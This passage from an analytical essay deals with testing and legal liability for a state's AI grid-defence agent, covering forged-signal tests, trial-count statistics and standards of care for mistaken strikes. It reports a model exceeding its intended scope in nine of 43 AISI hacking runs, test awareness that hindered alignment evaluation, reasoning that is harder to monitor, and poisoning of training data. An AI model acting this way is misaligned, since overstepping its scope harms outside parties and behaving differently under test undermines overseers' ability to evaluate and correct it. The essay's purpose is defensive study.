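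Reading the model's written reasoning will catch some of these mistakes, but perhaps fewer than before. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanation that A's agent gives the engineer is useful for finding evidence to check, but it is weak proof of why the agent chose the action.

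### Disputed cases, forged signals and a second machine

Ordinary tests compare an answer with the correct one. In a disputed case there may be no correct answer, because lawyers and officers who have all the facts still disagree about whether a conflict has begun. Testers can use this disagreement to select cases. They could show a large set of incidents to a panel of ten specialists and keep those on which the panel splits evenly or six to four. The agent passes a case if it reports the dispute and chooses a response that both sides would accept. It fails if it confidently picks a side, even the one that most of the panel favoured.

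Testing the agent on pairs of similar cases reveals more than testing it on single cases. A's engineers can change one fact that should matter, such as whether the intruder has disabled the protection relays, and check that the agent's response changes. They can then change a fact that should not matter, such as the name of the suspected state, and check that the response stays the same. They can also base cases on past crises. In 1998, for example, American officials suspected Iraq of intrusions that teenagers had carried out, so a case based on that episode would test whether the agent blames the obvious enemy. The engineers would have to disguise the case thoroughly, since a language model's training data probably includes the outcome.

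Tests with forged signals are easier to score because they have a correct answer. Testers should send the agent a status with a bad signature, an old permission that has been recorded and sent again, a false news report that war has broken out, and a comment inside the malware claiming that A's own ministry put it there. They should also send false reassurance, such as a forged message calling off the alert. They should test the clock too, because every permission expires at a set time, and an intruder who turns back the agent's clock can make it keep using an old permission after it should have expired. The rule layer should compare two independent clocks and treat the permission as expired if they disagree.

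A can test every case in the rule layer instead of a sample. The response table has nine responses and three statuses. If the layer also depends on five yes-or-no conditions, there are 9 × 3 × 32 = 864 combinations, which a computer can check in less than a second. Passing every check would prove that the layer never permits an action abroad without a listed target and a valid order. The proof covers only the logic, so it doesn't rule out an order forged with the minister's stolen signing key.

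The third group of tests puts A's agent against another automated system. Deeks recommends this for armed systems after imagining how two states' underwater vehicles might provoke each other into firing. A does not have B's software, but it can run its agent against copies of itself, an ally's agent and invented opponents that follow different rules. The engineers should measure whether each exchange escalates or dies down. They should also use a program to search for the opponent that causes the most trouble, because opponents that people invent will tend to reflect their inventors' assumptions. One of the first cases should be the chain in which B's malware reacts to the first isolation and A's agent then isolates more substations.

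These tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If a misconfigured test network gives an agent with hacking tools access to the internet during a naval standoff, B will see a real attack. According to TechSpot, after its incidents Anthropic began requiring outside evaluators to verify the boundaries of the test network, state clearly what is out of scope and watch the agents continuously. A should also physically disconnect the network for any test of active responses, because software settings failed in Anthropic's case.

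### What 30,000 clean trials would show

Suppose A wants to know that its agent will wrongly propose an attack abroad in fewer than 1 in 10,000 disputed cases. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives *rn* ≈ 3. So if an agent makes no errors in *n* trials, A can say with 95% confidence that:

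*r* < 3 / *n*

A hundred trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, A needs about 30,000 trials without an error. If the agent makes one error, it needs about 47,000 trials in total to meet the same standard. The engineers have to set the number of trials in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually pass a bad agent. If they change the agent to correct the error, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

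A could not run 30,000 trials on a live grid, because at one practice isolation a month they would take 2,500 years. In simulation, at ten minutes a trial, a hundred computers would finish them in about two days.

Showing that an agent is unsafe takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. TechSpot adds that the institute found no resulting real-world harm. With 43 runs, the true rate of such overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but a reasonable buyer would not need a more precise figure to judge the agent unsafe.

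The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet. Simulated trials usually meet neither condition. Nobody can write 30,000 unrelated crises, so the engineers would probably write a few hundred and have software vary the details. If they write 300 crises with a hundred versions each, and the agent tends to get all the versions of a crisis right or all of them wrong, A has in effect run 300 trials. The bound is then 1%, a hundred times weaker than the one A wanted.

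Making the tests resemble the real case is harder, because B chooses the real case. An error rate is an average over a range of situations, and an intruder who has studied the agent will look for a situation in which it fails. An agent that errs once in 10,000 random cases may err every time in the case that B prepares. Having skilled people try to break the agent is therefore more useful than running another 10,000 random trials, although their failure to break it can't be converted into an error rate.

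The simulator will have faults as well. TechSpot reports that an April review at Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments used to train its production models, for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations. If A's simulator has similar faults, some trials will come out clean only because the attack never ran.

The model may also notice that it is in a test. This can greatly change its behaviour, as when the sentence about testing made 20 models less willing to start a war. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how a frontier model's awareness of being tested prevented Anthropic from evaluating its alignment until interpretability researchers found a way to suppress that awareness. A's supplier might be able to do the same, but A probably could not do it alone. It is at least as dangerous if a defence agent, after thousands of simulated standoffs,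 treats a real one as another simulation, as Claude did with real companies.

A grid operator can reduce these problems by running the agent in shadow mode, in which it watches the live network and records what it would have done while people and older software do the work. The agent then sees real traffic and has fewer clues that it is being tested. Six months of this would show fairly well how often the agent would have bothered the engineers or cut off a contractor. It would show almost nothing about how the agent would behave in a war, because in most six-month periods no state attacks the grid.

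### Legal judgments that a machine may make

It may be wrong to let even a well-tested agent make a legal decision. The ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examines that view for one duty in the law of war, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

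Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the actual person or object to attack. When an operator sends a weapon to find, say, enemy vehicles of a certain type, nobody has yet done the fourth part, because the operator has chosen only a category and not a particular vehicle. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the specific thing the weapon attacks, so nobody can complete it until the weapon has found that thing.

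Sari's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a correct description of enemy tanks does not protect a tractor driver if the weapon mistakes the tractor for a tank. One could conclude from it either that the machine may perform the last part of the verification, or that such weapons are lawful only where that part requires no legal judgment. The second conclusion is safer, and it is workable given what Sari expects of the technology. He thinks that for the foreseeable future autonomous weapons will perform only late and limited steps, such as matching an object against a profile that people have defined. Matching is a factual task if the profile is good enough to distinguish tanks from tractors.

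A's rules for a confirmed conflict divide the work similarly. The table shows how Sari's four parts apply to a server on the minister's list.

| Part of verification | What people do before signing the order | What the agent does on the night |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Trace the server and find out who uses it | Record whether it is sending commands again |
| Assessing reliability | Weigh the intelligence and its sources | Check that two separate instruments agree |
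| Deciding what the target is in law | Judge whether the server is a military objective | Nothing |
| Picking out the target | List one server in the order | Confirm that this is the same server |

Because the order lists one server, the people who sign it can complete nearly all the verification beforehand. An order that covered "any server sending such commands" would leave the agent to find the targets, and A would face the difficulty Sari describes. Even with a single server, the facts can change after the order is signed. The law requires an attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, so the agent must stop if it finds a clinic's records on the server.

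Sari's argument does not help with the question that A's agent faces at 2:10 a.m., because the duty of target verification applies only in an armed conflict. The ability to lawfully match a tank to a profile does not entitle a machine to decide whether its country is at war, because nobody can write a profile for that. The ICRC's position is much stronger for that decision than for recognizing a listed server.

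### Who answers for a mistaken response

If A's agent still strikes by mistake, A's responsibility depends on how much care international law requires of a state using force in self-defence. The UN Charter does not specify the standard. Deeks sets out three possible standards and applies them to armed, uncrewed underwater vehicles, but warns that her conclusions are tentative because there is so little practice to draw on.

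Under strict liability, a state breaks the law whenever it uses force against an attack that was not happening, no matter how careful it was. Article 51 can support this standard if it is read as requiring an actual attack. Under objective reasonableness, an honest mistake is lawful only if a reasonable state could have made it with the information available at the time. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if it had made a mistake of fact, and Britain, France and several other states seemed to agree.

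Deeks thinks states are most likely to accept a standard of objective reasonableness. For automated systems, she believes this standard should include extra checks: very high confidence in the system's performance, friendly hackers who try to break it, and trials against an adversarial system. If states think a reasonable government would do less, she proposes a third, higher standard, an "abundance of caution", that would require these checks.

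In one of her scenarios, A's vehicles are flawed but passed the military's standard tests. At sea, they mistake two of B's warships passing lawfully through A's territorial waters for an imminent threat and sink both. In another, B has poisoned the vehicles' training data, and they mistake a cruise ship flagged to a third state, C, for a warship about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship, which has 1,000 passengers, and at a naval centre in C.

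| Standard | Flawed system | Poisoned system |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A is responsible to B | A is responsible to C, unless it can plead an event beyond its control |
| Objective reasonableness | A may escape responsibility if it proves that its design and testing were reasonable, but it may still owe compensation | A is probably responsible if B poisoned the data before A's tests; if B did so afterwards, the result is disputed |
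| Abundance of caution | A is probably responsible, since the extra checks should have found the flaw | A is probably responsible, unless its security was exceptionally good and nobody could have foreseen B's skill |

In the poisoned case, Deeks thinks that B's sabotage of A's system would usually be a forbidden intervention against A. The argument that B also caused an unlawful use of force against C is stronger if B could foresee that the vehicles would fire missiles. But C will learn of B's part only if A explains it, and C may already be preparing to retaliate. A would have to call C at once and perhaps open the system's records to C's investigators. A would also struggle to argue that the poisoning was unforeseeable, since researchers have already shown that poisoning a language model's training data can work.

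A practical advantage of strict liability is that the victim only has to show that A used force and that no attack was under way. The other standards depend on how A built and tested its system. Under them, A carries the burden of proof and may have to reveal to its rivals how its defences work. A government that refuses to disclose its test records will find it hard to prove that it was careful. The drawback of strict liability is that it treats a state that tested for years the same as one that never tested, so it gives less credit for the care that prevents accidents, although both still have to pay for the accidents they cause.

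The choice of standard also affects what A will call its response. If an honest and reasonable mistake excuses self-defence but not a countermeasure, and A's agent hits the wrong server, A has a reason to claim afterwards that it believed an armed attack had begun. That claim might reduce A's legal liability, but B would also take it to mean that A thinks they are at war.

A does not know which standard a court or an angry neighbour would apply, so it should build the agent to meet the strictest one it can. It should keep the test records, including the failures, in a form it could show to an outsider without revealing the thresholds. A's officials should also decide beforehand what happens to the agent after a mistaken strike. Deeks writes that a reasonable state would deactivate a system after such an error and retest it thoroughly. For A, that would mean defending the grid with blocking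 rules and tired engineers at the height of the standoff, so it needs to practise that too.
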